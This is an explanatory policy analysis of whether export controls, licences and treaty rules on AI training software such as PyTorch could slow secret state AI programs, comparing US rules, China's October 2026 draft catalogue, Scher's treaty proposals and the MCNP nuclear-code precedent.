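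In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export controls on AI models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. For example, if someone had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have needed no licence.

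A company could also have lost the exemption by training an open model much further. The limit on further training was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the computation used to train the most advanced open model. In the example above, the limit would be 10^26 operations.

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, also covered model weights produced in foreign facilities whose main components were controlled American chips. A state that secretly trained a model on smuggled H100s would have broken this rule too, but it provided no way to find the model.

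The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. inno3 says that the rule formally remains in place and that a policy statement could revive it. Even if revived, the rule would control chips and closed model weights, not PyTorch.

The latest American restrictions are about computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports on a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Some operators already doing this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

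A data centre operator can cut off a customer's access at once, unlike the publisher of a software library that the customer has already downloaded. One anonymous person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, estimated that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

### What an open-source licence can't do

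If PyTorch's developers released it under a licence that forbade its use in secret AI programs, it would no longer be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so an arms maker has the same rights to open-source software as a hospital. Licences for public datasets can be almost as permissive. Hugging Face, for instance, releases FineWeb under a licence whose main condition is that users credit the source.

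Some developers of open-weights models restrict how people use them. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, bans military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military purposes. Meta said this was unauthorized, but the researchers already had the weights.

A secret program would have little reason to obey a software licence. The copyright owner would first have to discover the program and might then have to sue it in the courts of the state that runs it. A strict licence mostly affects companies that work openly and don't want to be sued.

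#### Changing the licence later

An owner can publish the next version under stricter terms, but this doesn't change the terms of earlier versions. The Apache 2.0 licence, which JAX and vLLM use, grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. The BSD licence used for PyTorch has no such clause, but users generally assume that they can keep using versions released under it.

The database Redis also had a BSD licence until March 2024, when its owner announced more restrictive terms. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a continuation of the last open version, with support from Amazon and Google. Redis began offering an open-source licence again in May 2025. As with Terraform, the project split after the licence changed, and the old code remained available.

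Some open-source projects would be easier for their owners to close than others. PyTorch's BSD licence allows anyone to build a closed product from the code, so the current maintainers could keep their next version private. The Linux kernel would be much harder to close, because thousands of contributors own parts of it and its licence, like Slurm's, requires distributors to share their changes.

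A licence change would affect a secret program most if the owner of the software or dataset also stopped offering new versions for public download and instead checked each applicant before granting access.

### China's draft of October 2026

China's commerce and science ministries have drafted rules that cover training software much more directly than the American ones do. Their Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. The AI part has 23 entries, with six to be banned from export and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm JT&N. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology. They can freely export anything that isn't in the catalogue but must register the contract, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*.

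Most of the proposed AI bans concern sensitive uses or data, such as malicious code that rewrites itself to avoid detection, agents for defence systems, and models trained on what China calls "core data". The restricted entries are more relevant to training software. One covers the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of three criteria. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, checked them against existing models:

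| Criterion | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | None; the largest runs used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 |
| Among the world's top ten on some measure | Unclear, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body |

The measures for the top ten include performance, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. A model could therefore qualify because of one narrow strength.

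According to ChinaTalk, "core technology" includes not only the weights but also important checkpoints, underlying source code, the model's architecture, and technology for optimizing training and speeding up inference. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes another restricted entry, for technology that connects chips, handles faults and schedules communication in clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerators. Libraries such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed do some of this work, so a Chinese equivalent could need a licence if it met the draft's performance thresholds.

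The parameter criterion can cover a mixture-of-experts model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is less than 5% of the computing criterion.

These thresholds are too high to cover everything that would help someone break the draft treaty. A training run like the Swiss one for Apertus 70B would use about six times the computation the treaty allows. China's large-model entry would cover the code for such a run only if the model ranked in the top ten on some measure. The 2-trillion-parameter limit will probably catch more models over time. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

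#### What happens to open releases

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation of how the rules would work once they are final. For a restricted model, they would treat different kinds of release as follows:

| What a Chinese company does | Proposed treatment |
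|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use the model through an app, website or API (a connection for other programs) | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run independently | Export, with a licence required |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Export, with an automatic licence |
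| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence would let a company go ahead almost as soon as it files the paperwork. China would therefore still allow open releases, but the government would learn about them before they happened. It could later stop a particular release by refusing the licence. American companies don't normally have to file anything before they publish training software.

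The exemption for public technology applies once the company has published the code, so the ministry can stop the release only beforehand. ChinaTalk points out that this also gives companies a reason to publish before the rules are final.

The ministries have proposed this exemption for the AI entries only. China controls dual-use goods separately, and inno3 found no exemption for public software in the main texts of those controls. New dual-use controls on robots are due to take effect on 29 December 2026. They will cover software for walking robots, including systems for training their AI models, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). A Chinese developer might therefore have less legal protection when publishing robot-training software than when publishing a library for language models.

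#### What is already in force

The catalogue changes are still a draft, but from 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. The duty also applies to exports that were already under way on 16 October. It covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of it. JT&N stresses that registering an export is different from getting a licence for it.

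The announcement leaves unclear whether putting code on a public website counts as one of these exports. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to Chinese state media said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI company, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. It is too early to tell whether the ministry would ever refuse a major open release.

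The public consultation closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson's November news report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, described the rules as a draft, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December.

Companies may already be reacting. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for keeping its weights private.

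### What the treaty proposals would restrict

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would place other research under monitoring. Scher calls the first category banned research and the second controlled research. His later paper discusses how inspectors could check compliance but leaves open where to draw the line between the two categories.

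One of Scher's proposals would have major AI companies and researchers submit their results to the authorities before publishing. His precedents include the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone creates them, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government stop the publication of some patent applications. He notes that computer scientists who work in public code repositories would have to stop doing so in high-risk areas.

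The rule would be a big change for open-source projects. PyTorch's developers typically make dozens of changes on a working day, and anyone can follow the discussion. If the rule covered PyTorch, they might have to discuss each change privately until an inspector approved it. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed up the reviews, but someone would still have to decide which improvements were dangerous, which would be hard because a faster kernel helps a hospital's chatbot as much as a prohibited training run.

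Inspectors could also review training data. Scher mentions limits on synthetic data and on which models developers may use to generate it. He also suggests capping code at perhaps 5% of a model's training tokens, to make the model less useful for AI research. SmolLM3 would have exceeded that cap, since Hugging Face chose 10% code for it. Scher expects authorities would have trouble defining which data improvements to ban.

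#### Keeping new methods and data secret

Scher also considers non-proliferation of algorithms and data, in which AI companies keep their unpublished methods and their best training data from spreading. He concludes that this "would initially delay restricted research projects" but couldn't provide "ongoing assurance" that the projects had made no progress.

This is a substantial limitation for a treaty meant to last for decades. A hidden team can make its own discoveries, and a state may already have stolen some methods before the treaty takes effect. Algorithmic secrets are also hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. For example, Hugging Face's repair for SmolLM3, adding each chip's number to a shared seed, is short enough to mention in a conversation.

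Restricting research could still slow progress a great deal. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and loss of funding would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A simple calculation shows why that matters. The trend that Scher and colleagues cite would make a hidden cluster 27 times as effective after three years. If progress fell in proportion to research effort, the gain would be

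3^(3 × 0.10) ≈ 1.39 at 10% of the effort

3^(3 × 0.01) ≈ 1.03 at 1% of the effort

Progress would probably fall by less than this, because a state could put its best researchers into the secret program and AI systems could do some of the research. But even a much smaller reduction would probably hinder a secret program more than any attempt to recall old software.

Scher gives "intrusion software" as an example of earlier international export controls on software. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control software related to breaking into computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also cover the tools they used to find and fix faults. The group narrowed the wording in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. Rules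 on training software would also affect legitimate work, because developers use the same libraries for harmless and prohibited models.

### A nuclear code with controlled distribution

MCNP, a program that simulates how neutrons and other particles move through matter, is a long-running example of controlled software. Nuclear engineers use it to design reactors and radiation shields, but it could also help with nuclear weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory develops the program, and a centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes it to approved applicants, who may not pass it on.

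People who can't get MCNP have alternatives. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started OpenMC in 2011, and anyone can download, change and share it. An international group that began at the physics laboratory CERN developed Geant4, which is also open. Researchers at Tsinghua University in China and the Kurchatov Institute in Russia have written their own programs for similar calculations.

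Programs like OpenMC aren't perfect replacements for MCNP. Users have compared MCNP with experiments for decades, so engineers have good reason to trust its results on many kinds of problem. Someone switching to OpenMC might have to repeat some of those checks. The American government also knows who has officially received MCNP and can stop giving them new versions. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much refusing access to MCNP delays a foreign nuclear program, but the existence of alternatives suggests that the delay is limited when the underlying science is public.

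The closest AI counterpart to MCNP is a training library that a leading company has always kept private. PyTorch is more like OpenMC, because it has been public since 2017 and anyone may copy it. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely mainly on controlling uranium and plutonium, much as the drafters of AI treaties rely on controlling chips.

### For and against restricting future releases

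The best candidates for restriction are specific items that nobody has published yet. Kernels for a new chip, improved methods for training across distant sites, and difficult reinforcement-learning tasks could help a hidden program with a limited number of chips. If their developers kept them private, the program would have to build its own versions or do without. Restricting general frameworks would achieve much less, because a copy of PyTorch that is never updated still works on the chips it supports.

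The main practical objection to delaying releases is that lawful users would lose the improvements too. Suppose an update lets chips generate 80% more text, about the gain that vLLM's developers reported for a large model in 2024, and that a secret program has 10,000 chips while lawful users have a million. If a government delays the update by six months, the secret program loses the equivalent of 4,000 chips working for a year, and lawful users lose the equivalent of 400,000. A government might accept that loss if it thought the secret program was close to something catastrophic, but delaying every routine update would be hard to justify.

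American free-speech law is another obstacle. In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that an American court might temporarily block the publication of dangerous technical knowledge, but that the block is useless once someone else publishes it. An American ban on publishing a new training method could fail too if a Chinese team released an equivalent, so the two countries would at least have to coordinate their rules.

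Secrecy could also make the software less safe. A Microsoft engineer found the hidden fault in xz because he could read the code, and outside programmers found errors in Sakana's AI-written kernels for the same reason. Fewer people would check a private library. Its owner could give selected experts access, but they might miss a fault that a stranger would have found while looking into something else.

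A rule that made new training libraries private would also strengthen the companies with the most computing power, unless it gave other lawful developers access. Google and OpenAI can maintain their own training software, while universities and small companies depend more on shared libraries. Giving other developers access would mean checking thousands of users, any of whom could leak the code. The rule would also give Chinese developers more reason to move to Huawei's software, which the US government couldn't withhold.

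Safety researchers also depend on open tools. They use PyTorch to examine what happens inside models and to test ways of making them behave better. The Allen Institute's public checkpoints let them study how a model changes during training, which they can't do with a company's closed model. Scher and colleagues want a treaty partly to give researchers time to solve safety problems, so a broad ban on training software would undermine that goal.

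Their draft would allow this work, because it requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.6 trillion tokens. A treaty could keep general frameworks public for research on that scale and restrict only methods designed for much larger runs or for training across hidden sites. But many methods work at both scales, and Scher warns that badly designed controls could suppress legitimate research.
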